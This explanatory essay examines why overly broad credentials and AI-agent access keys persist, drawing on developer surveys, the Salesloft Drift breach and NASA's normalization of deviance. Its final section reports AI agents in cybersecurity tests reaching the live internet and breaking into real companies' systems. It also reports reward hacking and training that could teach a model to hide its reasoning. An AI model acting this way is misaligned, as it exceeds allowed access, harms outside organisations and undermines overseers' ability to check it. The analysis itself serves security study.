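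The developers who would not go back mostly thought the credential was unimportant. Eight answers gave the reason that it did not belong to a live system (the questionnaire's example was a prototype that would never ship), and six that it protected nothing of much value. Either judgement may have been correct at the time. But if the prototype later gains users, its developer has already decided not to look at the credential again. Rahman and colleagues also warn that attackers can use a low-value credential to reach something more valuable.

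The nine who meant to remove the credential gave 15 answers when asked why they had not done so at once:

| Reason for the delay | Answers |
|---|---:|
| Unsure which tool or method would solve the problem | 4 |
| Removing it now would put a deadline at risk | 3 |
| Tried, but it was too difficult in the time available | 3 |
| Removing it now would break other teams' services | 2 |
| Too many other exposed credentials to remove them all at once | 2 |
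| Other | 1 |

The table is based on few answers because three-quarters of the developers did not reply. It shows that these reasons exist but not how common they are, and the researchers warn against generalising from it. Some developers in trial runs worried about being blamed, so the researchers made the final survey anonymous. The company also later rescanned its code and required teams to replace exposed credentials by a set date, so an override there was less likely to become permanent than at a company with no second check.

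The most common answer was not knowing what to use instead, which fits other research. *It Should Be Easy but…* (2025) found that developers trying secret management tools for the first time struggled with poor documentation and confusing websites. These tools store keys outside the code, which is the standard fix, but learning one takes far longer than pasting in a key.

### What developers do after a leak

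*Pushed by Accident* (Krause, Klemmer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 109 developers in autumn 2021, and 33 of them (30.3%) had experienced a leaked secret. The sample included 50 freelancers from the hiring site Upwork and 59 GitHub users. Only about 1% of the 5,310 GitHub users invited took part, and those who did may care more than most about the subject.

When asked how they had dealt with a leak or would deal with one, 59 developers (54.1%) mentioned revoking or replacing the secret. Only six (5.5%) mentioned using short-lived or regularly replaced secrets to prevent harm. Both figures are probably too low, because people don't list everything they do in a free-text answer. The gap still suggests that developers think of replacing a secret as a response to an emergency and seldom as routine maintenance.

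In summer 2022 the researchers also interviewed 14 developers who had been through a leak. Most had revoked or replaced the secret, but a few had done neither, even though they knew it had leaked. Almost all complained about the time and money needed to adopt a tool for managing secrets, which often meant rewriting parts of existing projects. About half found these tools hard to maintain afterwards. One described colleagues avoiding the company's controls by working in a repository under a personal account.

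Time pressure features in both studies, and GitGuardian likewise blames leaks on "people under time pressure making local decisions". That is an interpretation, since its scans detect keys but don't show why they leaked. Potdar and Shihab's research found no link between time pressure and the number of comments marking code as temporary. Deadlines may matter less when developers take a shortcut than when they later have to choose between removing it and starting the next piece of work.

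### Who knows about the access, and who owns it?

In the support-ticket example, the only person who had promised to narrow the key left in the fifth month. Studies of temporary code give some indirect support for this mechanism, since the person who wrote a "fix this later" comment was usually the one who removed it. Rahman and colleagues give a few examples of what happens when somebody else comes across an old shortcut. Seven of their 113 respondents said the scanner had stopped them over a secret that was already in the code. One had only sorted some configuration settings alphabetically, and pointed out that this introduced no new secret.

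That developer could have reported the old secret or found out what it was for, but was only tidying a file. Nobody has measured how often a shortcut remains after its author leaves the team, so departure is the least well documented of the five mechanisms.

An agent often uses a machine account, which belongs to a program, so the account stays open when the company closes a departing employee's accounts. Unless the company names an owner, no routine event prompts anyone to ask whether the machine account should still exist.

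Three recent surveys from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, suggest that many companies have not settled this. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that the newest covered 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), a third of these IT and security professionals were unsure how often their organisation replaced its agents' credentials, and another 9% said rarely or never. Those who were unsure may have colleagues in another department who know, so their answers don't show that the credentials never change.

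The identity software company Strata sponsored another of the surveys, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). Strata (2026) reports that 21% of organisations keep a live inventory of their agents and that 28% can trace an agent's actions to a responsible human in every environment. It also describes ownership as fragmented, because 39% of respondents placed it with security, 32% with IT and 13% with an AI department. But if each respondent named one department, this split shows only that companies assign the job differently, and each company could still have a clear owner.

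Oasis Security, another seller of identity software, commissioned a survey that included a more direct question. BriefGlance's *AI Identity Security Lags, Exposing Enterprises to Growing Risk* reports that the survey sampled 383 professionals in August and September 2025. According to SC Media's *Firms lack confidence securing non-human identities*, 51% named unclear ownership and excessive permissions as major problems, and 78% had no documented policy for managing AI identities. Both sponsors sell a remedy for the problem their survey describes, and a respondent can call ownership unclear even if nobody has forgotten a particular key.

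### What might break

Even a conscientious owner can hesitate to restrict a key that has worked without trouble for a year, because something nobody remembers may depend on it. Without logs, the only way to find out is to narrow the key's access and wait for complaints. GitHub avoided that risk by leaving its older customers on the broad default.

Removing a shortcut also tends to be fiddly. At the company Rahman and colleagues studied, developers who removed a flagged secret needed 6.6 attempts on average before the scanner accepted their code, compared with 2.6 for those who ended up using a one-time override. A few extreme cases, some with hundreds of attempts, pull these averages up. Removal is difficult partly because deleting a secret from the current file leaves it in the project's history, where the scanner still finds it.

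Sometimes removing the shortcut is certain to break something. Once the billing team relied on the support-ticket agent, narrowing the agent's key to the original two operations would break the invoice lookups. Two of the 15 developers in the table gave this kind of answer, saying they expected removal to break other teams' services.

Agents probably make such dependence more common, because they often reuse existing access. More than half of the respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey said agents at least sometimes inherit access originally meant for people or other systems, and 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. If an agent shares a key with a nightly backup job, restricting the key's permissions to limit the agent may stop the backups. The safe method is to give each its own key first, but that turns one small task into several, each requiring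 agreement from whoever runs the other system.

### Two days of work against a small chance of a large loss

A sensible team might leave the broad key alone even if it knew exactly how to narrow it, as an invented example shows. Suppose narrowing the key would take the support-ticket team two days at $2,000 a day, or $4,000 in total. While the key stays broad, an attacker or a mistake by the agent has a small chance each year of costing the company $5 million in lost customers, legal fees and repairs. The team's own share of that would be about $100,000, mostly from emergency work and delayed projects. For simplicity, assume that narrowing the key removes the risk entirely.

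The expected loss is the yearly chance of a loss multiplied by its size. Over one year, cleaning up pays if the expected loss is more than $4,000.

| Yearly chance of the loss | Team's expected loss | Company's expected loss | Who gains from the cleanup? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 0.05% | $50 | $2,500 | Neither |
| 0.5% | $500 | $25,000 | The company only |
| 5% | $5,000 | $250,000 | Both |

The company breaks even on removing the shortcut at a 0.08% yearly chance of an incident (4,000 ÷ 5,000,000), and the team at 4% (4,000 ÷ 100,000). Between those two figures, it is rational for the team to leave the shortcut in place, even though that is a bad decision for the company. If the agent will run for five years, the break-even points fall to roughly 0.016% and 0.8% a year. That narrows the disagreement, but at a 0.5% yearly chance the team would still rather leave the key as it is.

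Narrowing the key on the first afternoon would have been worthwhile for the team. It might have taken an hour and cost $250, less than the team's own expected loss of $500 a year. Once six people rely on the agent, the cleanup could also disrupt their work. A 10% chance of a $10,000 interruption adds $1,000 to the expected cost of the cleanup and raises the team's one-year break-even point from 4% to 5%.

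Delaying the fix looks even cheaper. If the yearly chance of a loss is 0.5%, a month's delay costs the company about $2,100 in expected losses but the team only about $42. Meeting almost any deadline is worth more than $42 to the team, and that will still be true next month.

Both should also leave some shortcuts in place. If the key opened only a test help desk full of made-up tickets, and the worst outcome were a $50,000 nuisance, a 0.5% chance would mean an expected loss of $250 a year for the whole company. The $4,000 cleanup would take 16 years to pay for itself. Several of the developers who told Rahman and colleagues that they would not go back may have been in this position. The reasoning fails if the test key also opens something valuable, and it is easy to misjudge what a key opens, as the owner of the radio firmware did with the exposed GitHub key.

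In practice, nobody knows the yearly chance of an incident, and a team can learn little about it from a few years without one. At 0.5%, a team has a 97.5% chance of seeing no incident in five years. At 5%, which would justify the cleanup even on the team's own budget, it still has a 77% chance. A team whose key has never caused trouble can't tell which row of the table applies to it, and over time the risk may come to seem normal. If the team removed the key, it would probably see no incidents either, so nobody could show that the two days' work had prevented one.

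The 14 interviews by Krause and colleagues fit this account, though they were not designed to test it. A few participants had adopted precautions because these cost less than another leak, and one said that a start-up had taken all its measures only after its first leak. The interviews also suggest a deterrent that the table leaves out, which is that a developer who returns to an old shortcut may have to admit having taken it. The researchers heard of an entire team being fired over a leak, and they worry that such punishments discourage people from reporting problems. One interviewee had dealt with a leak without asking anyone and had not fixed it adequately.

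### Salesloft Drift

In August 2025 a thief copied data from hundreds of companies using tokens that customers had granted to Drift, a chatbot that talks to visitors on companies' websites. The sales software firm Salesloft had bought Drift the year before. The Record explains that customers typically connect Drift to other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

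The connection used OAuth, so an administrator approved Drift once and Salesforce issued it tokens. An access token usually expires fairly soon, but a refresh token lets the application get new ones without asking the administrator again, so the approval can last for years. Drift held these tokens in its own cloud account, so anyone who broke into Drift could also reach its customers. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) suggests that most customers never considered this risk and saw only an approved app.

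The break-in began months before the thefts. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which summarises an investigation by Google's security firm Mandiant, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, downloaded code and added a guest user. According to the final summary, the intruder also used GitHub personal access tokens to search for secrets and took some that Salesloft kept in environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it starts. The intruder then entered Drift's Amazon cloud account and took the customers' tokens.

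CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder first got into GitHub or moved from there to Amazon. SpecterOps infers that secrets stored in GitHub gave the intruder access to Amazon. This fits the final summary, but Salesloft has not confirmed it or said whether anyone had left those secrets there temporarily, so the intrusion can't be attributed to a prototyping shortcut.

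The thief relied on the tokens still working. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report for Google, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the thief exported large amounts of data from Salesforce customers from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thief did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce because the tokens were genuine. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, an estimate of how many the thief could have reached rather than a count of confirmed thefts.

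The thief was mainly after more credentials, and searched the stolen records for Amazon keys, passwords and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Customers sometimes paste these into support requests. Workday, one of the companies affected, advised its customers to replace any credentials they had ever shared in a support case, according to *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, a public list of victims. A key that a customer pasted into a support ticket could therefore be useful to a thief long after the problem was solved.

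Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known use. On 28 August Google confirmed that the thief had also used tokens for Drift's email connection on 9 August to read a very small number of accounts. Google revoked those tokens too, but they seem to have remained valid for about a week after the Salesforce tokens were revoked. Salesloft could not cancel the ordinary keys that customers had used to connect Drift to other services, so it had to ask each customer to cancel them.

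Most of these companies were still using Drift and had approved the connection on purpose, so their tokens were not a permanent gap in the sense used here. Periodic expiry would have helped them less than it might seem, because an intruder inside Drift's cloud account could have taken the new tokens too. Lack of expertise is not a convincing explanation either, since the victims included the security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and CyberArk, and CyberArk's main business is protecting credentials.

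SpyCloud, which sells protection against identity theft, is the clearer case of access that outlasted its purpose. SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident* describes the company as a former customer of Salesloft and Drift, but its token still gave access to SpyCloud's Salesforce records. SpyCloud had to tell its own customers that the thief had exposed data about their dealings with the company. It disconnected the token as soon as it learned of the theft. SpyCloud could have done this when it stopped using Drift, and Salesloft could have deleted its copy of the token when it lost the customer.

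Fear of breaking something can't easily explain why neither did. Disconnection disrupted active customers. When Salesforce cut off Salesloft's other products as a precaution, sales teams could no longer import records or log their activity in Salesforce. Salesloft also took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September, which removed the chatbot from customers' websites. As a former customer, SpyCloud had no chatbot to lose. It has not said when it stopped using Drift or whose job it was to end the connection, but removing the token would probably have taken a few clicks.

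## Is this normalization of deviance?

Normalization of deviance is a theory about how people come to believe that a known fault is safe. Diane Vaughan developed it by studying NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. But people can leave a shortcut in place without believing it is safe, for instance because they are busy or nobody is responsible for the key.

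In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, Vaughan (1997) describes how, before the Challenger disaster, engineers and managers repeatedly found evidence that part of the shuttle was not working as designed. They examined the evidence, officially classed the problem as acceptable, and used that decision as the starting point for the next one. A team that never looked at what its agent's key allows has not gone through this process.

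### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. Each joint had a primary ring and a secondary ring as a backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. They departed from that norm in steps:

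1. In 1977, a pressure test showed that the joint opened slightly under load when it should have closed. Thiokol did not expect this to cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable".
2. In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. Thiokol blamed holes in the putty that shielded the ring and tested other ways of applying it, while flights continued.
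3. In February 1984, gas damaged two rings on one flight. Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, and a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion had held in a laboratory test. NASA approved the next flight, accepting that some erosion might occur.
4. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found soot behind a primary ring and, for the first time, heat damage to a secondary one. Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable".
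5. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that one primary ring had never sealed. Gas had burned 0.171 inches into it and damaged the backup. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on launches and then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's.

Vaughan considers the first acceptance of damage the critical one, because it set a precedent. By 1984, engineers were judging erosion against a limit that Thiokol had calculated on the assumption that the primary ring would seal. Erosion of 0.05 inches, once considered a fault, was now comfortably below that limit. The erosion found in 1985 was 0.171 inches, nearly twice the limit.

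One of NASA's precautions also made the damage seem normal. Technicians tested each joint by pumping in air, and they raised the pressure to make sure that a ring that passed really sealed. Engineers knew that the extra pressure could blow holes in the putty and let in more hot gas. As the pressure rose in two stages, the share of flights with damage or leakage at the nozzle joints went from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Engineers had expected more erosion, so they took the increase, which Vaughan calls a routine signal, as a sign that they understood the joint.

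She also describes mixed signals, in which several good flights follow a warning, and weak signals, which people dismiss as unlikely to recur. Her example of a weak signal is the cold launch of January 1985, because nobody expected Florida to have another run of freezing nights like that one.

The Presidential Commission's evidence makes this example less convincing. Later in 1985, Thiokol measured how quickly a compressed ring sprang back to close a gap. At 75°F (24°C) the ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds, but at 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Thiokol sent Marshall the result more than five months before Challenger's launch. Although the test did not measure erosion, it was a clear warning about the cold.

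### Why Vaughan called it a mistake

Vaughan worked through NASA's records in the US National Archives and found that managers had followed every rule for deciding on a launch. The Thiokol engineers who opposed the final launch had themselves recommended earlier flights despite the damaged rings. Vaughan rejected the conclusion many people drew after the disaster, that managers had known the launch was dangerous and had put the schedule first.

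The evening before the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold by telephone. Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), but they had prepared their charts in a hurry. Some of the data suggested the rings would hold at 30°F, and some showed damage at 75°F. Marshall's managers attacked the argument, which did not meet NASA's usual demand for quantitative proof. During a private break, four Thiokol managers reversed the recommendation. When they rejoined the call, nobody at the other sites learned that the engineers still objected.

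Meanwhile, Marshall's most senior decision-maker had been listing the people to call to stop the launch. That is hard to explain if the managers had already decided to fly whatever the risk.

Vaughan still gives the schedule a large role. NASA had won funding by promising Congress frequent flights that would help pay for themselves, and after the fourth flight it declared the shuttle "operational". Engineers then needed strong data to interrupt the schedule, but could not interrupt it to collect that data. She concludes that the disaster was a "mistake, not misconduct", because the engineers and their managers were conforming to the norms of their workplace.

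Vaughan's evidence against deliberate wrongdoing is stronger than her evidence that everyone followed the rules. NASA's problem-reporting rules required Marshall to report the launch constraint to the next level of management, but the Presidential Commission found that this level apparently never knew of it. In *System Effects*, she maintains that everyone at the agency knew about the erosion, but the head of the astronaut office told the Commission that no one the astronauts knew had been aware of the problem. She also argues that managers who thought the launch unsafe could have waited for the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. Waiting would have been safer, but those temperatures were still below the engineers' limit.

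The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, judged the reasoning more harshly. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he compared it to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board responded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that people playing Russian roulette know they may be about to die, whereas NASA's staff believed each flight was safe. Both can be right, because Feynman was judging the argument and the Board was describing what people believed.

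The Board was investigating the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Insulating foam had broken off at launch and damaged a wing. Foam had struck earlier shuttles too, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. After a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, managers set a deadline for corrective action, then postponed it until after Columbia's final flight. NASA did ground shuttles, sometimes for months, when a fault was clearly dangerous, but managers were not willing to delay flights for problems they had learned to regard as minor.

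In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) recalls that she predicted another accident at the end of her 1996 book on Challenger. That prediction counts in the theory's favour. The Board's agreement with the theory is weaker support than it appears, because Vaughan's CV lists her as the author of the chapter that compares the two disasters.

### What a quiet year is worth

Each safe shuttle return strengthened NASA's belief that the damage was tolerable. A team with an overly broad access key can likewise take each year without a disaster as evidence that the key is safe. But even if the chance of disaster is 5% a year, the team has about an 86% chance of going three years without one (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95).

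A team can calculate how much those years should change its estimate of the risk. Suppose it thinks the key is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 5% yearly chance of disaster, or safer, with a 0.5% chance. Three years without a disaster are 85.7% likely with the dangerous key and 98.5% likely with the safer one. After those three years, the probability that the key is dangerous therefore falls from 50% to only 46.5% (0.857 ÷ (0.857 + 0.985) ≈ 0.465). The team would need more than 47 years without a disaster to bring it down to 10%.

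NASA had the same difficulty. Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at roughly 1 in 100,000. Before the Challenger accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. The chance of that was 79% by the engineers' estimate and almost 100% by the managers', so 24 flights were too few to show which estimate was closer.

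A period without incidents is evidence against a very large risk. If the yearly chance of an incident were 50%, only one key in eight would go three years without one. These calculations assume that the risk stays constant, but a key may become more dangerous as an agent takes on new work or more people learn how to attack it.

Many teams that deploy agents may never get the kind of warning NASA got from its near misses. NASA recovered its boosters and took them apart after each flight, so it had direct evidence of a fault in the form of burned rings. Feynman complained that NASA used the safe landings to explain this evidence away. An overly broad key shows no such damage. If an agent never uses its permission to delete accounts, there is nothing to inspect, and a team without logs may not even notice when the agent does use it.

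### From shuttles to AI agents

People applied the theory to software before AI agents were common. Luu's *Normalization of deviance* (2015) used workplace anecdotes to argue that software companies often come to accept poor and risky practices. In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger extended the argument to AI in an essay. Willison (2025) quotes and discusses it in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*.

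Rehberger argues that companies treat a model's output as reliable even though the model does not always follow instructions, particularly when an attacker has planted some of the text it reads. They let that output trigger consequential actions. Because this usually goes well, they gradually relax or skip human oversight and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

This argument is about trust in a model's output, which is separate from the scope of the agent's key. A company can distrust every answer and still give the agent an administrator key. But the two problems make each other worse, because when people stop checking an agent's actions, the key's scope may be the only remaining limit on the damage.

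Willison had also been worrying about whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm. The shuttle's history suggests that even a disaster may not be enough. After Challenger, NASA created a new safety office but, as Vaughan recounts, did not give it the direct authority the Commission had recommended. The safety offices at NASA's centres still got their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. Budget and policy decisions later undid some of the other reforms.

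Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, make the most detailed case that the theory applies to AI. The paper, from September 2026, is about the companies that build the most advanced models, not about permissions. It compares them with the organisations behind Challenger, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and identifies four mechanisms:

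- Production pressure makes safety work look like delay, so people who want to slow down have to prove that there is a danger. In AI, the pressure comes from competition between laboratories and between the United States and China.
- False assurance from prior success means treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. A laboratory may do this when a model passes its tests and causes no visible trouble after release.
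- Structural secrecy means that the division of work keeps information from the people who could act on it, even if nobody hides anything. At Three Mile Island, operators had become used to handling small faults informally, without reporting them. In a laboratory, a safety team's concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release.
- Erosion of independent oversight happens when inspectors come to rely on the organisation they inspect. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf, and AI laboratories largely write and enforce their own safety policies.

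Applying these mechanisms to an agent's key takes some inference. Production pressure and false assurance carry over easily, since teams have deadlines and years without incidents. Structural secrecy could arise if a security team's list of keys shows each key's name but not its permissions. The fourth mechanism fits least well, because there was no inspector whose independence could erode in cases such as Moltbook and the support-ticket pilot.

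Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is consistent with normalization but does not prove it, because a laboratory that revises its safety policy may simply be learning. They suggest checking whether the changes follow new safety information, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest normalization. A company could use a similar test on its agents by checking whether it widened their access after finding that a task needed it or after falling behind schedule.

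They also acknowledge that a new field may have no mature standard to deviate from, in which case whatever companies commonly do becomes the baseline. This is a serious problem for claims about how far to trust a model's output, where no long-established limit exists, but less so for permissions, where least privilege is an established rule. A developer who writes "narrow key after pilot" clearly knows that rule, but someone who accepts a platform's broad default may not. It makes little sense to say that a person who doesn't know the rule has normalized a deviation from it.

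Another objection concerns how researchers choose their cases. Suppose 1,000 companies get used to a broad key and ten of them suffer a disaster. An investigator who studies only those ten will find the same habit every time and never see the other 990, where it did no harm. Barkett and colleagues accept that their three cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found evidence for the theory in every industry it covered, from healthcare to rail. But the review collected studies that apply the theory, so it doesn't show how common drift is either.

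### Rival explanations

A broad key might instead stay in place because nobody knows what it allows, somebody has knowingly accepted a small risk, the organisation has drifted under cost pressure, or nobody has time to fix it.

Rasmussen's classic account of drift, *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), describes people at work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. Beyond the first the organisation goes bankrupt, beyond the second the workload becomes unbearable, and beyond the third accidents happen. Managers push for efficiency and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves everyday practice towards the accident boundary. Safety campaigns push in the opposite direction.

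This can happen without anyone examining a warning and explaining it away. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Decisions about its design, cargo, passenger numbers, docking and timetable all contributed. The people who made them worked in different departments and organisations. Each had local reasons to save money or time, and none could easily see the combined effect.

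Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) traces Rasmussen's influence on later safety researchers, including Sidney Dekker. According to Barkett and colleagues, Dekker described how drift builds up as each small adaptation makes the next easier to justify. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, which shows that the account is coherent, but not that any particular company behaves this way.

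The explanations lead to different expectations about warnings, records and what people do after a near miss. The table shows what we would expect under each one if the support-ticket agent deleted a real customer's account by mistake and staff restored it within an hour. These expectations are inferences from the theories rather than findings.

| Explanation | Warnings beforehand | Records | After the deleted account |
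|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization of deviance | People notice them, investigate and decide they are tolerable | A series of approvals, each relying on the last | The team treats the easy recovery as a safety margin and carries on |
| Ignorance | Nobody recognises them | No mention of the excess access | The team is surprised and quickly narrows the key |
| Deliberate acceptance | People weigh them against the cost of a fix | A decision with reasons, if anyone wrote it down | The team recalculates and may change its mind |
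| Drift under cost pressure | Different people each see a small part | Many small changes, none presented as a decision about risk | The team fixes the immediate fault, and the old pressures resume |
| Lack of staff | People take them seriously but cannot deal with them | Overdue tasks and requests for help | The team wants to narrow the key but has to postpone it |

Ignorance best explains the PocketOS case, if its founder is right that nobody there knew what the token could do. It also fits the case of the radio firmware developer who misjudged an exposed GitHub key and revoked it promptly after checking.

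Some people accept the risk knowingly. GitHub did when it left existing customers on its broad default, and so did some developers who told Rahman and colleagues that they would leave a real credential in their code. Deliberate acceptance is harder to separate from normalization than the table suggests, though, because NASA also accepted its risks in writing. A 1981 document set out a process for judging before each flight whether the remaining risks were acceptable. A team is accepting a known risk if it compares each year's risk with its original limit. If it uses only last year's risk as the standard, the limit can move a long way without anyone choosing to move it, even when the team has signed a risk form.

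Drift towards the easiest option fits the Railway users who switched to a broader token when a narrow one failed. They had no series of warnings to reinterpret, and the change could take an afternoon. Drift could also explain how the support-ticket agent ended up handling invoices, since the billing team and the engineer each made a small, reasonable decision.

The reasons developers gave Rahman and colleagues for delaying the removal of a credential give some direct support to shortage of time as an explanation. Staff shortages also played a part at NASA, which cut its safety workforce while the flight rate rose. But Vaughan points out that NASA's safety staff could not run their own tests and depended on the project's engineers for information. A larger staff with the same limits might have approved the same flights. Cost pressure can also cause a shortage, so both explanations may apply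 to the same company.

Approval habits are the closest match to normalization, though an imperfect one. Some developers told Salerno and colleagues that they had become less careful over time. Repeated safe outcomes may have lowered their guard, as Vaughan's theory would predict. But these developers were individuals clicking through prompts, most of which were probably harmless. At NASA, a group of specialists knew that a part had failed to work as designed and agreed in formal reviews to keep using it.

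Investigators should be careful when looking for signs of normalization after an incident. Rasmussen points out that people almost never follow work rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by "working-according-to-rules". After any accident, it is easy to find somebody who broke a rule by doing what everyone usually did. A missing review or a skipped approval prompt may therefore be as common at companies that have had no incident.

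Nobody seems to have published a record of an agent's permissions like the O-ring files, with dated warnings, the reasons for accepting them and the decisions that followed. Without such a record, ignorance and convenience explain most of the known permission cases at least as well as normalization does, and with fewer assumptions. Normalization may still help explain why a team keeps a key after learning how much access it gives. The best place to look for evidence is an organisation that records its near misses. AI laboratories have begun to publish reports on some of theirs, including one from OpenAI, cited by Barkett and colleagues, on agents that escaped a test environment in July 2026.

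## Do AI laboratories leave such gaps in their own test environments?

In 2026 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, disclosed that advanced AI agents they were testing had acted against real people and companies over an open internet connection. Anthropic had believed the connection in its tests was closed, while AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

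Like a prototype, a test environment has no customers, so loose controls seem to put nobody at risk. When Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills, it runs them without the safeguards that block misuse in the released versions, to measure everything they can do. It acknowledges that this is safe only if the environment contains them.

### The connection that should have been closed

The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into another machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access.

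On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached Hugging Face's live systems during a test, and two days later Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model reached the internet from an environment supplied by Irregular, an outside testing partner, and gained access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic counts these as three incidents because four of the runs affected the same company, whose website had the same name as the fictional target. In that incident, the most serious of the three, the model obtained credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

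Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the search began, and notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed anything. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, about three months earlier.

In September Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. That brought the total to seven runs, and the January run had gone unnoticed for about seven months. A much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. All four incidents occurred in environments from the same partner, but Anthropic's account doesn't establish whether one gap stayed open from January to July or similar errors occurred separately.

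Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. We can't tell from this how often models misuse an open connection, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the other runs had one. But the small number helps explain why nobody noticed. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company watched some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It doesn't give the sample size. If it had picked 1% of the runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been about 6% (1 − 0.99⁶). With a 10% sample, it would have been about 47%.

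### How each side could assume the other had checked

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about it. The July report doesn't explain what each expected the other to do, so what follows is partly inferred from how they divided the work.

Irregular supplied the test environment and Anthropic the prompt. Irregular's staff could inspect the network settings, but they may not have known that this test had to be offline, since some cybersecurity tests need the internet. Anthropic's staff knew this, but the settings were in Irregular's system. Each company could have had only half of the information needed to see the problem, even if neither hid anything, which is what Barkett and colleagues mean by structural secrecy.

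The prompt may have made the error harder to spot. Its statement that there was no internet access did not restrict the network. Somebody reading the transcript later would see that statement first, and could easily assume a real company's address was made up for the exercise, because such exercises often include realistic details.

Relying on a partner can be worse than working alone. Suppose each company's check detects nine in ten open connections. If both companies check independently, they miss one in 100. If only one checks, it misses one in ten. If each skips the check because it trusts the other, they miss all of them. A company working alone is less likely to skip the check because it has no partner to rely on.

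In July Anthropic listed several precautions that it or Irregular could have taken, including testing every route to the internet before the exercise began and reading the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. Trying to load a public web page from the test machine would probably have revealed the problem. By the end of August Anthropic had concluded that it was relying largely on a single defence, the environment's configuration. When the configuration was wrong, nothing else stopped the model from reaching outside systems.

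General neglect of security doesn't explain this well. In early April, Anthropic's security team had started a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to customer data or to the files that make up its models, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. In the same month that it was introducing these blocks, its model was reaching the internet from another organisation's machines. Anthropic now says that the security work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

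The July report suggests that evaluations got less attention because an environment containing only fictional companies may look low-risk, with nothing real to steal. That reasoning may hold for a test help desk full of made-up tickets, but it fails for an agent instructed to break into other machines, because its most dangerous permission is its connection to the outside.

Anthropic had also overlooked at least one other gap, on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models' answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were still missing in February, when the company published its first Risk Report, and the report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the missing filters increased the real-world danger, partly because most of the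 conversations were short. But it has since raised its assessment of what the risk was in February from very low to low, and it now thinks it more likely that it has other such gaps it doesn't know about.

### A month without changes

The August report also describes reward hacking, a problem in training. Models learn partly by practising in reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring. If the scoring is flawed, a model can learn to collect the reward without doing the work. Anthropic therefore reviews its environments before and during training.

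By spring 2026, teams were producing environments faster than Anthropic's systems could vet them, and a person had to judge each one that the automated checks flagged. Anthropic found that new flaws were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them.

It also found that some training runs had accidentally scored the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasons. The company traced the accident to several misconfigurations, and in the process discovered other problems caused by "messy code accumulating over time".

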